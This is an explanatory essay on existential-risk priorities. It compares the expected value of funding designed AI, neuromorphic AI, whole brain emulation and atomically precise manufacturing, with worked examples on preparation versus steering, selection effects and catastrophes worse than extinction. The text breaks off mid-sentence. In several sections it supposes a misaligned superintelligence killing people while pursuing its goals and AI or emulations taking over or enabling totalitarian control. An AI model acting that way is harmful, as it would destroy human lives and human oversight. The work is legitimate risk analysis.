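# Comparing the expected value of technology paths that differ in catastrophe risk

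## What is being compared when technologies carry different risks of catastrophe?

A technology path is a possible future identified by which transformative technology arrives first. Comparing these paths is a way to set priorities when several powerful technologies may arrive in an unknown order and each could cause a disaster from which humanity would not recover. The comparison belongs to the study of existential risk, a field between philosophy and policy research that deals with threats to humanity's whole future. Four candidates recur in the literature: designed AI, which programmers build without copying a brain; neuromorphic AI, which borrows working principles from the brain; whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain; and atomically precise manufacturing, proposed machinery that would build large products by placing molecules exactly.

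In practice, the one comparing these paths is usually a funder. Suppose designed AI will probably come first and looks dangerous, while emulation will probably not come first but might be safer if it did. The funder can pay for research that makes designed AI safer, or for neuroscience that gives emulation a better chance of arriving first. To choose well, the funder needs rough estimates of how likely each path is, how much risk it carries and how good the future would be for those who survive it. The funder also needs to estimate how much a given sum of money would change any of these.

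### Risk and value on a path

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how severely. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local but terminal for its victims. He called dangers "existential" only if they are both global and terminal. An existential catastrophe, in this sense, is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

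The second half of that definition includes disasters that don't cause extinction. Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang" and listed three other kinds of existential disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation emerges but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation slowly loses the things people value. So a technology can cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, which matters particularly for emulation.

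*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's threshold is "incredibly and unnecessarily high" because it puts planetary-scale mass suffering in a lesser class. Bostrom did say that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. But the objection matters when calculating expected value, because a path that leads through a terrible war to recovery counts as survival. The war lowers that path's expected value only if the analyst subtracts its harm from the value of surviving.

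Conditional risk is the probability of existential catastrophe given that a particular technology arrives first. There are no past cases to calculate it from, so it has to be judged from the available evidence. Bostrom also treated risk as depending on the evidence people had at the time. He argued that the first atomic test carried an existential risk because there was some concern then that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know this is impossible.

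The risk of catastrophe given that a technology arrives first includes whatever happens later on that path, as well as the launch itself. If emulation comes first and emulated researchers then build a designed AI that kills everyone, those deaths count toward the risk of the emulation path. The risk also depends on the kind of world in which the technology would arrive first. If emulation arrived first, designed AI probably proved hard to build, and that difficulty could make the world safer or more dangerous even if the emulations themselves changed nothing.

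The expected value of a choice is the average of what its possible outcomes are worth, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Applied to a single path this gives the path value. Write *r* for the conditional risk, *S* for the value of the future if humanity survives and *C* for its value after a catastrophe:

path value = (1 − *r*) × *S* + *r* × *C*

The expected value of the whole future is then the sum of the path values, each multiplied by the probability that its technology arrives first. These probabilities add up to one only if the list includes a path on which none of the named technologies arrives.

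Suppose, with invented numbers, that designed AI has a 90% chance of coming first and a conditional risk of catastrophe of 20%, while emulation has a 10% chance and a conditional risk of 10%. Survival is worth 100 on either path and catastrophe is worth 0. The designed AI path is then worth 80 and the emulation path 90, and the expected value of the future is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 90 = 81. If survivors on the emulation path end up in a harsher society worth only 80, the value of that path drops to 72, below designed AI's 80, although its risk is still half as large. Setting *C*, the value of catastrophe, at zero is also a simplification. Zero suits extinction fairly well, but a lasting tyranny might be worth less than nothing. If one path risked extinction and the other such a tyranny, equal risks of catastrophe would not be equally bad.

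### The four technologies

**Designed AI** requires computing hardware and research into algorithms, and Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks these would be enough. A superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human in almost every field, could be dangerous if it had the wrong goals. In Bostrom's illustration, people ask one to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A superintelligence with better goals might instead prevent catastrophes by advising governments and speeding up defences against other technologies. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group's researchers hold that people can slow its development but cannot prevent it. Asking for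 this delay makes sense only if one expects superintelligence before 2040, whereas published assessments of the other three technologies still focus on whether and how anyone could build them.

**Neuromorphic AI** copies certain key features of the brain's architecture but not the rest. Eth reports that Bostrom considers it the most dangerous of the three routes to human-level machine intelligence. It would be messier than designed AI, and so harder to align with chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that an emulation might inherit from the person scanned. Like any capable AI, it might help people manage other dangers, but Eth identifies no protection specific to it. It is hard to say how close it is, partly because AI can borrow from the brain to varying degrees and there is no agreed threshold for calling it neuromorphic. Eth wrote in 2017 that researchers would first have to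 understand how the brain works well enough to write algorithms based on it, which requires more conceptual insight than emulation but less detail.

**Whole brain emulation** would involve scanning a brain in great detail, turning the scans into a model, and running the model on enough hardware (*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 2014 notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*). The resulting software would be easy to copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that emulations could quickly outnumber humans, that competition among them might eliminate happiness and humour in favour of productivity, and that billions of copies of one loyal mind could staff the army and police of a permanent totalitarian state. Loyal copies might also help prevent a catastrophe, because two hostile powers could each contribute trusted copies to joint inspection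 teams and so enforce a treaty on dangerous technology that neither would otherwise have confidence in.

Estimates from 2008 put emulation at around mid-century, and *Superintelligence* gave roughly the same date. Much depends on how detailed the model must be. Neuroscientists already know how all the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* connect, but the physicist Richard Jones argues that a human emulation is infeasible because it would have to simulate the brain's molecules. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes that can study living synapses in large numbers. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, emulation got 0% among the most-cited AI authors and 46% among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence. The Foresight Institute's undated *Advancing safe AI neurotech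 BCI and WBE for AI alignment* calls emulation "a theoretical construct" and notes that its supporters don't agree on the best way forward.

**Atomically precise manufacturing** was largely conceived by Eric Drexler, who pictures desktop factories that read a data file, take in common elements such as carbon and nitrogen, and guide reactive molecules into position. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reports his projections that a machine could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours and that a stock of such machines could double just as quickly. A small workshop could then make new weapons cheaply and in large numbers. In 2002, Bostrom ranked the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct by rough probability and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war and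 badly programmed superintelligence. Open Philanthropy was less worried about "grey goo", the runaway replicator of popular fear, because someone would have to design it deliberately and might not be able to. Bostrom also thought that molecular-scale medicine might one day end the threat from biological weapons.

In 2015, it was unclear whether anyone could build such factories. A 2006 review by the US National Academy of Sciences had found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not treat them as reliable predictions of what real machines could do, and a Royal Society report was dismissive. Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on a method. The three other specialists Open Philanthropy consulted expected it to take longer. That decade has passed, but this is only weak evidence about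 feasibility because the forecast depended on investment and agreement.

### Why the first arrival matters

The order in which technologies arrive matters to humanity's survival because the first can change the conditions under which the rest appear. If each technology carried a fixed risk independent of the others, the chance of surviving them all would be the same in any order.

Developing one technology before another can change who holds power. Shulman cites economic models in which an economy of emulations doubles every few weeks or faster. At that pace, a country that let emulations work without restriction could soon outgrow countries that regulated them, and perhaps disarm those countries. Its rivals would have a reason to drop their own rules before that happened. Whoever leads then may decide how, and how carefully, anyone develops the next technology.

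The pace of later inventions would change as well. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happen within a decade, so that penicillin and the atomic bomb arrive almost together. Faster progress is not obviously good or bad here. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence would shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive replicators and an adequate defence. He thought that developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence, though it would greatly help emulation. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes this passage and objects that a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make matters worse. The disagreement depends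 on the balance between attack and defence, which neither author estimates.

Technologies also differ in how hard they are to control. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large plants that inspectors can find, whereas Bostrom expected destructive nanotechnology to need neither. Such a capability is very hard to take back once many independent powers have it, so he wanted defences in place before it spread. The problem a technology poses therefore depends on whether it is first developed in one well-guarded laboratory or in twenty.

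None of this would help the funder if no one could influence the order in which technologies are developed. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could change the pace of development and potentially the order. He called this policy differential technological development. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. Bans can be worth having even if they sometimes fail, just as locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition also seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without a direct ban.

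### Where the question came from

Bostrom's paper of 2002 asked what could permanently end or cripple humanity's prospects, and, as part of its policy discussion, which technologies ought to come before which. Over the following decade the discussion narrowed to emulation and designed AI. At the Singularity Summit of 2009, a conference on advanced AI, an informal poll asked workshop participants whether emulation would allow a safer entry to artificial general intelligence, and the vast majority thought so, according to Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*

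Shulman then asked, in a 2010 paper, how evolutionary pressure among emulations would affect existential risk. In online discussions that year, people asked more directly whether funders should support emulation rather than research on safe designed AI, and whether that choice follows from which of the two would be safer if it came first. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon also questioned whether anyone could advance emulation without hastening AI modelled on the brain.

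Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), asking in what order humanity should want its most powerful technologies to arrive, and whether anyone should promote research on brain emulation given what else that research might produce.

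## Why might the safest path not be the best one to work on?

A funder who is convinced that emulation is safer than designed AI still doesn't know what a grant for emulation research would achieve. If designed AI will almost certainly arrive first whatever anyone funds, emulation's safety does little good, and the money may achieve more by making designed AI slightly less dangerous.

### What one percentage point is worth

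The earlier formula for the value of a path can be rewritten as *U* = (1 − *q*)*V* + *qD*, where *q* is the probability of catastrophe if that path is taken, *V* is the value of survival and *D* is the value of catastrophe. If *p* is the probability of each path, total expected value is the sum of *pU* over all paths.

In an example with invented numbers, path A has a 90% chance of happening and a conditional risk of 30%, while path B has a 10% chance and a conditional risk of 10%. On both paths survival is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, so expected value equals the percentage chance of survival. Path A is worth 70 and path B is worth 90, so the overall expected value is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 90 = 72, which means humanity has a 72% chance of surviving. One unit of expected value is therefore one percentage point of survival, or 100 basis points.

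The funder can try to improve this total through preparation, meaning work that improves the outcome if a given technology arrives first. Cutting A's risk from 30% to 29% raises the value of path A from 70 to 71. Since A has a 90% chance of happening, this adds 0.9 to the total. Cutting B's risk by one percentage point also raises the value of path B by 1, but B has only a 10% chance of happening, so the total rises by 0.1.

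Steering, by contrast, is effort that changes which technology arrives first. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B adds 0.2, because it replaces a future worth 70 with one worth 90 in one case out of a hundred. A point of preparation for A is therefore worth four and a half times as much as a point of steering towards B, and nine times as much as a point of preparation for B, even though B is three times safer than A.

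In general, preparation that cuts a path's risk by a small amount *x* adds *p*(*V* − *D*)*x*. This gain depends on how likely the path is (*p*) and how much a catastrophe would destroy (*V* − *D*), but not on the current level of risk. Steering that moves probability *x* from A to B adds (*U* of B − *U* of A)*x*. For a given *x*, this gain depends only on the difference between the path values, so it is the same whether B starts with a 10% chance or a 40% chance.

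In this example, preparation adds more than steering even if path A is much more dangerous. If A's risk rises to 95%, path A is worth 5 and the total falls to 13.5. A point of steering then adds 0.85, far more than before, but a point of preparation for A still adds 0.9. If survival and catastrophe have the same values on both paths, a point of steering beats a point of preparation for A only when A's risk exceeds the other path's by more than the probability that A comes first. When that probability is 90%, the gap between the risks has to exceed 90 points. If it were 50%, a gap of 51 points would be enough.

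The formula gives the rate at which points of steering exchange for points of preparation, but the funder has to find out separately what each point costs. In the first version of the example, a grant that shifts the order by five points adds 1.0 and is a better buy than one that takes a single point off A's risk. A technology may well carry a 95% risk because nobody knows how to make it safe. Preparation could then cost so much per point that steering is the better use of funds, even though each point of steering is worth slightly less.

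Success in one kind of work also changes the value of the other. If researchers reduce A's risk from 30% to 20%, they add 9 to the total and halve the value of steering, from 0.2 per point to 0.1. Once A's risk reaches 10%, steering adds nothing. If steering raises B's chance of coming first to 50%, cutting B's risk by one point adds 0.5, as much as cutting A's by one point. A funder who expects steering towards emulation to succeed therefore has a reason to prepare for emulation too.

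Some work might help whichever technology comes first. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Differential progress* describes "differential intellectual progress", which means improving humanity's values and means of cooperation before making further rapid technological progress. If such work lowered the risk on both paths by one point, it would add 1.0, more than lowering the risk on either path alone by a point, and the funder would not need to guess which technology was coming. It is unclear whether such general work could lower either risk by that much.

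### Shulman's argument about marginal effort

Shulman drew this distinction in 2010, in a comment on an online proposal that people should pursue emulation to safeguard humanity. (A participant in another discussion credited the comment to him, and its mention of a recent talk in Oxford fits his seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), held there on 27 January.) He reported that researchers at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two groups that studied the risks of advanced AI, agreed at the time that it would probably be better for emulation to come before designed AI, but he warned that further analysis might overturn this view. He said it was much less clear that speeding up emulation was the best project for reducing existential risk, because the level of risk under each order of arrival is different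 from the effect that a little more effort would have on risk.

One of Shulman's doubts concerned lead time. The theory needed to build a safe designed AI might be slow and impossible to hurry, whereas governments might set up institutions to manage emulations fairly quickly once they saw emulation coming. In that case, early funding should go to the theory. But Shulman also allowed for the opposite, that regulating emulations might require decades of building political influence. Another commenter in the same discussion thought that preparing for emulation might only require analysis and institutions that are ready when the technology arrives, while safety in designed AI would require control over how people develop it. This gives some support to starting with designed AI.

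Shulman also argued that when people can see a transition coming, many of them will work on it, including skilled people with only weak incentives to care about the distant future. Someone who plans unusually far ahead may therefore achieve more by working on whatever will arrive with little notice. In its profile *Whole brain emulation*, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours expects researchers to emulate the roundworm *C. elegans* before they can emulate a human, which would give society time to adapt. The group counts this in emulation's favour, and it does make the path safer. By Shulman's reasoning, it also makes early work on that path less valuable, because others will take up the work once the worm has been emulated.

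His remaining doubt was that scanning brains and learning how they work could help people build powerful AI well before anyone completes an emulation, as the AI researcher Shane Legg had suggested. Funding for scanning would then mainly speed up AI development, and more of the resulting AI would be neuromorphic.

Suppose the example also has a path N, on which neuromorphic AI comes first, with an invented catastrophe risk of 50%. If survival is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, path N is worth 50. Each percentage point of probability that moves from A to B still adds 0.2 to the expected value, but each point that moves from A to N subtracts 0.2. A grant that helps neuromorphic AI as much as emulation therefore leaves the expected value unchanged. If the grant moves three points to neuromorphic AI and one to emulation, it lowers the expected value by 0.4, even though emulation is still the safest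 of the three paths and the grant made it more likely.

Someone in the 2010 discussion replied that these doubts did little to weaken the case for emulation, since they were mostly open questions that could go any way. Shulman answered that he had mainly wanted to distinguish the technology most likely to lead to survival from the best use of additional effort. The first reply seems right about lead time, where Shulman himself gave reasons on both sides. It is less convincing about neuromorphic AI, because if neuromorphic AI is more dangerous than designed AI, any help that emulation research gives it counts against that research.

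Other participants also raised doubts. One expected designed AI to come so much earlier that funding emulation would be a waste of money. Another observed that working on emulation doesn't slow down anyone who is building other kinds of AI. This matters because steering takes probability away from path A only if emulation arrives before designed AI. A third comment accepted much of the safety case for emulation but argued that an extra dollar would do more for safe AI, because quite a few people were already working on emulation and very few on safe AI. Arguments like this need regular updating because they depend on who else is in the field.

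### Can emulation research avoid helping neuromorphic AI?

Salamon said that emulation requires hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, which is the knowledge needed to interpret the images. She thought the pace of hardware would be hard to change. Imaging could be automated, and some of this had already been done successfully. She considered computational neuroscience the most likely bottleneck, and a funder could pay for more of it. But progress in all three also speeds up AI modelled on the brain. She left open whether emulation or this kind of AI would gain more, and said the part of her whole argument she was least certain about was whether people could make emulation come first.

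*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* presents this worry as a dilemma. Researchers have to partly understand the brain before they can emulate it. If that partial understanding isn't powerful, they have made little progress toward emulation. If it is powerful, AI developers will probably use it to build more capable systems. On this view, the harm comes from the intermediate results, and a successful emulation might well be worth its own risks.

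The dilemma counts most strongly against research into the brain's algorithms, and less against work that only records how neurons connect, because a wiring diagram doesn't explain how the brain learns. A reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes roughly this exception. Its author would guess that an unspecified emulation project does net harm, but thinks that mapping the connections of whole brains may well do good, and is enthusiastic about some of these mapping projects.

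So a funder might pay for scanning and avoid paying for models of neurons. Whether this would help emulation come first depends on what is holding emulation back. 80,000 Hours suggests that if emulation only requires scanning a brain and simulating it accurately, scanning and simulation will probably be the limits, rather than knowledge. Funding scanners would then speed up emulation with relatively little benefit to neuromorphic AI. But if Salamon is right that computational neuroscience is the bottleneck, better scanners won't do much to change which technology comes first, and the research that would change it is the research AI developers can most easily use.

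More recent evidence favours Salamon's view of the bottleneck. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a forum analysis, divides emulation into scanning a particular brain and working out the rules by which neurons compute and change. Scanning a human brain would be an enormous industrial job, with something like 16,000 microscopes running for a year, but it is feasible according to the post. The rules that govern learning over hours and days are harder to work out. Researchers would have to watch particular synapses change over time, but their sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue, so they can look only once. Most existing simulations leave out learning altogether.

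Even so, the same analysis estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would make that AI arrive only about a day sooner. If that is roughly right, the danger of helping neuromorphic AI is small for a grant of this size. The estimate depends on emulation being a small part of neuroscience and on neuroscience contributing little to current AI, so it could be far too low if someone found a learning rule in the brain that worked better than current methods.

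### What would a hundred million dollars buy?

Trying to influence which technology comes first works best when both are likely to arrive at around the same time. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on chapter 14 of Bostrom's book, lists such timing for brain emulation and AI among the conditions under which promoting emulation looks better. The 2026 analysis does not expect this timing. It estimates that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will probably arrive within five to ten years. Expert forecasts for emulating a human brain begin in the mid-2040s, and these are mostly for simulations that run for a few seconds.

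That leaves one scenario in which early funding might still matter. General AI arrives first, governments recognise the danger and halt further development, and researchers use existing AI to complete emulation before the halt breaks down. The emulations then somehow help humanity reach superintelligence safely. Emulation is no longer racing to be first in this scenario, but this is one of the few cases in which someone has calculated a grant's effect on existential risk.

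The calculation starts with how much sooner funding would produce the first emulation. Human-level AI could redo most of the work researchers do before it arrives, so spending $100 million now would bring the first emulation forward by an estimated 0.3 months, or only about nine days.

Those nine days matter only if the halt would have collapsed during them. Suppose emulation takes *T* = 12 months to complete once general AI exists, and the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. The probability that the halt lasts *T* months and then collapses within the next Δ = 0.3 months (nine days) is approximately *h*Δ*e*^(−*hT*). This is small if *h* is very low, because the halt will probably outlast the wait for emulation, and also if *h* is very high, because the halt will collapse long before emulation is ready. It is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, at Δ/(*eT*) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or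 about 0.9%. The true *h* is unlikely to be exactly 1/*T*, so the author lowers the estimate to 0.3%.

The author then estimates the chance that the scenario happens at all, giving a 10% probability that emulations would be useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% probability that world politics permits a halt, which makes 1% for both. The author assumes that having emulations in time would, in that scenario, reduce existential risk by 1,000 basis points, or ten percentage points. Multiplying everything gives 0.003 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. Smaller grants reduce risk more per dollar. The author gets 1.5 basis points per billion for a grant of $10 million, which might be worth making, and 0.05 for a grant of $1 billion, partly because fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation and the field could not absorb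 so much money quickly.

None of these inputs is a measurement, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls its framework deliberately stylised. According to a note added to the post, the author worked on it with an AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote most of the appendices. The working for the one-day estimate is in the appendices. The post also leaves out possible harms from emulation. The assumed benefit in the favourable world is more than 30,000 times the expected benefit of the grant. Raising the chance that emulations would be useful from 10% to 50% would multiply the expected benefit by five, which is small compared with that difference. Somebody could therefore accept the whole case for emulation's safety and still conclude that the money should go elsewhere.

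### The selection effect

So far the example has treated the difference in risk between A and B as the benefit of moving from one to the other. This can be wrong even if both risks are estimated perfectly. In a follow-up comment, Shulman noted that some of the uncertainty is about algorithms and the technological landscape, and some is about how effective people's interventions would be. Nobody can change how hard it is to design an AI, but that difficulty can affect both which technology arrives first and the risk.

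Suppose, again with invented numbers, that designing AI is hard in half of all possible worlds and easy in the other half. Designed AI arrives first on path A, and emulation arrives first on path B.

| World | Chance that B comes first unaided | Risk if A comes first | Risk if B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard (half of worlds) | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| AI is easy (half of worlds) | 0% | 40% | 30% |

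Overall, B comes first 10% of the time and A 90%, as in the original example. B comes first only in hard worlds, so its conditional risk is 10%. A comes first in four-fifths of the hard worlds and all the easy ones, so its conditional risk is (0.4 × 20% + 0.5 × 40%) ÷ 0.9, or 31.1%. Someone who compares these figures will think that making B come first removes 21.1 points of risk. But it removes only 10 points in either kind of world, lowering the risk from 20% to 10% in a hard world and from 40% to 30% in an easy one.

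The other 11.1 points arise because A and B come first in different mixes of worlds. Five-ninths of the worlds where A comes first are easy worlds, which are 20 points more dangerous whatever the order, and five-ninths of 20 is 11.1. B coming first shows that the world was one of the safer ones if it happened unaided, but not if a funder paid for it.

If a large programme doubled B's chance in hard worlds from 20% to 40% but had no effect in easy worlds, where designed AI arrives too soon for anyone to catch up, the overall probability of B would rise by ten percentage points. Calculated from the apparent gap, the chance of survival would rise by 2.1 percentage points, but the real gain would be 1.0. If preparation for A lowered A's risk by one percentage point in both kinds of world, it would still add 0.9 points. In this version of the example, allowing for selection roughly halves the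 value of steering but does not change the value of preparation.

Selection can also hide a benefit if hard worlds are more dangerous, perhaps because a longer wait gives rival states time to build up enormous stocks of hardware. If we swap the risks in the table, so that hard worlds have risks of 40% and 30% and easy worlds 20% and 10%, the conditional risk becomes 28.9% for A and 30% for B. Emulation then looks slightly more dangerous than designed AI, even though causing it to come first would still reduce risk by 10 percentage points in every world. To correct for selection, we therefore have to judge whether worlds in which AI is hard are safer, rather than simply marking down the apparent benefit of the safer technology.

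Writers on prediction markets have debated the same problem in response to futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions by betting on what will follow from each option. The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that a conditional probability gives the chance of an outcome if you observe an event, which may differ from its chance if you cause the event. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes an imaginary US election in which the choice of president has no effect on whether the country suffers a nuclear attack. The probability of an attack is 2/7 if someone intervenes to install either candidate. But the probability given that a candidate actually wins differs between the two, because something else influences both the election and the attack. Similarly, the difficulty of AI influences both which technology comes first and whether a catastrophe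 follows.

Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, says that making some decisions at random and looking only at those solves the problem, since a random decision carries no hidden information. This could work for a city council that makes hundreds of similar decisions, but not for the order in which transformative technologies arrive, which happens only once and which nobody can randomise. An analyst instead has to estimate the risk of each order at each level of difficulty, then average over difficulty using the same weights for both orders. The weights should be based on the worlds in which the funder's money could change the order, which in the example above are only the hard ones.

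### When a catastrophe is worse than extinction

The comparison so far also relies on the assumption that all catastrophes are equally bad. In the original example, path A has a 30% risk of catastrophe and path B has a 10% risk. If a catastrophe on path A means extinction, worth 0, but one on path B leads to something worse than extinction, worth −200, then path B is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70, the same as path A. Path B is still only a third as likely to end in catastrophe, but steering towards it no longer adds any expected value. If a catastrophe on path B is worth −300, the path's value falls to 60, and shifting probability from A to B does harm.

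The value of −200 is an average across catastrophes on path B, so they need not all be horrific. If four out of five were extinctions worth 0 and the fifth were a lasting regime of torture worth −1,000, the average would be −200. A small chance of an extremely bad outcome can therefore cancel the benefit of a much larger reduction in the overall risk of catastrophe.

The original 2010 proposal for pursuing emulation conceded that a failed transition through emulation might cause more suffering than one through designed AI, because a sociopath with the powers of an emulation might take an interest in torturing people, and an AI pursuing some arbitrary goal would have less reason to. It suggested emulating a thousand people at once, in the hope that the decent majority could restrain the few who turned out to be dangerous. This safeguard assumes that the majority stays in control while some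 emulations copy themselves or run faster than others. One respondent instead disputed the assumption that such suffering would be worse than extinction, writing that he would prefer indefinite torture to ceasing to exist. Under his valuation, the calculation above would have the wrong signs.

The claim about suffering rests only on a plausible idea about motives. Nobody in the discussion estimated how often a failed emulation transition would end in such suffering, and that frequency determines whether the average is −200 or close to 0. The claim is slightly more credible because it came from someone arguing in favour of emulation.

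Designed AI might also lead to outcomes worse than extinction. GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015) presents a simple model of the effects of advanced AI arriving sooner. It uses median estimates from participants in a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, who put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. It also assumes that a safely developed AI would remove nearly all the other risk. Under this model, it was unclear whether faster AI would raise or lower the chance of extinction. The model counts only extinction, and Brian Tomasik, a writer on the reduction of suffering, commented that this omission could determine whether speeding up AI is a good idea. He argued that an AI that destroyed humanity would probably go on to colonise space and might create suffering there, whereas extinction from other causes would leave space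 empty. He therefore thought that people who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness should oppose speeding up AI, even if it lowers the total risk of extinction.

If Tomasik is right about designed AI, the two paths are no longer tied. With catastrophe valued at −200 on both, path B is still worth 70, but path A falls to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = 10. A point of steering towards B now adds 0.6, and a point of preparation for A adds 2.7. Both are three times what they were when catastrophe was worth 0, so their ranking hasn't changed. A very bad catastrophe changes which of these two kinds of effort is better only if it is worse on one path than on the other. The concession in the 2010 proposal therefore weakens the case for steering towards emulation only to the extent that a cruel emulation would be worse than what a badly designed AI would do.

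A funder who fears cruelty on the emulation path has reason to prepare for that path, even if they choose not to speed it up. When a catastrophe on path B is worth −200 rather than 0, cutting B's risk by one percentage point adds 0.3 to the total instead of 0.1. Preparation can also make a catastrophe less terrible without making it less likely. If limits on who may copy and run emulated minds raised the value of a catastrophe on path B from −200 to −100, the path would be worth 80 instead of 70. The total would then rise by 1.0, which is more than the funder would gain by cutting B's risk by three percentage points.

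## Would brain emulation before AI lower the total risk?

The examples so far assume that emulation is safer than designed AI. The fullest argument for this is in Salamon's talk on joint work with Shulman, and chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes many of the same points. Salamon and Bostrom both expect emulated researchers to be able to build designed AI, so putting emulation first may mean facing two dangerous transitions instead of one. This lowers the total risk only if the emulations reduce the risk of the second transition by more than the risk of creating them.

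### The case for emulation

Salamon argues that any digital mind would be powerful because people can copy it as fast as they copy other software and run it faster than a brain. With plenty of hardware, one such mind could quickly become billions. Copies of one mind might cooperate more easily than human colleagues do, and a mind that can design AI might improve itself. A designed AI with these powers would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and she argues that most changes on that scale would kill us. She compares building one that leaves human life intact to threading a needle, because minds could have such a wide range of goals.

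An emulation would have many of the same powers as an AI, but its goals would come from a particular person, who presumably cares somewhat whether other people live. Bostrom had two doubts about this, according to *Superintelligence 27*. An emulation might be good enough to do paid work without being accurate enough to keep the scanned person's values. Humans are also often not very nice, so it isn't clear that human nature is a good template.

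Eth thinks emulation would tolerate mistakes better than designed AI. The brain copes with small disturbances, so small errors in the model might not matter. Psychologists and psychiatrists already have some experience diagnosing antisocial tendencies, and nobody has comparable experience with designed AI. He adds that billions of minds of human-level intelligence already exist and none has taken over the world. This comparison is weak because none of those people could copy themselves or think a thousand times faster than everyone else. Small errors could also matter even if the emulation works, because a damaged brain can go on working while the person's character changes.

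Another supposed advantage is that people understand human minds better than they would an unfamiliar AI. Salamon argues that this would let them prepare more of the safety measures before the technology exists. Bostrom replies that we know much less about how modified emulations would behave, and that programmers could design an AI to be easy to understand. So this advantage is greatest for unmodified emulations.

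Emulation might also reduce the pressure to neglect safety. In an arms race, AI developers can gain speed by giving up some safety. A commenter in the 2010 discussion argued that emulation is closer to all or nothing, because a copy that works at all will have roughly the motives of the original. If so, a developer in a hurry has little safety to give up. But this argument conflicts with Bostrom's doubt about accuracy. If a crude emulation can do useful work, the developer can save time by leaving out whatever would make it humane.

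Salamon also describes a much more controlled arrangement, in which an organisation could test someone repeatedly from the same saved state, learn how that person behaves, and then put copies into carefully defined roles. She compares this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which guards can watch every inmate, and calls it dystopic. Moral objections might well prevent it. She thinks that even without such control, emulations might think long-term because they could live indefinitely, and might treat further risks seriously after seeing one radical change in technology.

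### A lead of four thousand years

One argument for developing emulation first is that fast emulations could have more time to work out how to build AI safely. Salamon says that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If a country with a similar lead reached emulation first, and could run its emulations a thousand times faster than a brain, they would experience four thousand years before the rival caught up. At a hundred times human speed, they would experience four hundred years.

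The leader would need a lot of hardware. Running one emulation at a thousand times human speed takes roughly as much computing power as running a thousand at human speed. A team of one hundred emulations working at that speed for four thousand subjective years would therefore need enough hardware to run a hundred thousand at human speed.

This is hard to combine with a slower take-off, another advantage that Bostrom considered. He suggested that the take-off might be slower because emulations might use hardware inefficiently, leaving less spare computing power for a sudden expansion, or because they might be faster and more numerous than humans without being much cleverer. But hardware scarce enough to slow the take-off would probably be too scarce to give the leader thousands of years. A slower take-off gives people more time to respond, but makes it more likely that several competing powers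 end up with the technology, which he thought was probably bad.

Which of these happens may depend on whether scanning, hardware or modelling matures last. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* credits Bostrom with the point that the order affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, the first emulations will probably be slow and expensive, and society can watch them improve. If the last step is an insight into how to model neurons, the necessary scans and computers may already exist, and a large population of fast emulations could appear soon afterwards. *Superintelligence 27* therefore questions whether emulation would bring the slower transition.

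Running fast might also help emulations supervise AI experiments. Salamon observes that emulations would speed up along with their computers, so an AI program that ran faster on new hardware would not seem faster to them. This would help them keep track of the program, though people with ordinary brains would still fall behind.

### Surviving both transitions

If human researchers can design AI, emulated ones can do it faster. Salamon therefore calls emulation "not a stable state" and expects a world of emulations to lead either to AI or to a lasting halt to research.

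Suppose, with invented numbers, that designed AI carries a 30% risk if humans build it first, while creating emulations carries a 10% risk. This 10% covers only the first transition, not the whole emulation path. If *r* is the risk when emulations go on to build AI, humanity survives both transitions with probability 0.9 × (1 − *r*). Emulation first is safer only if

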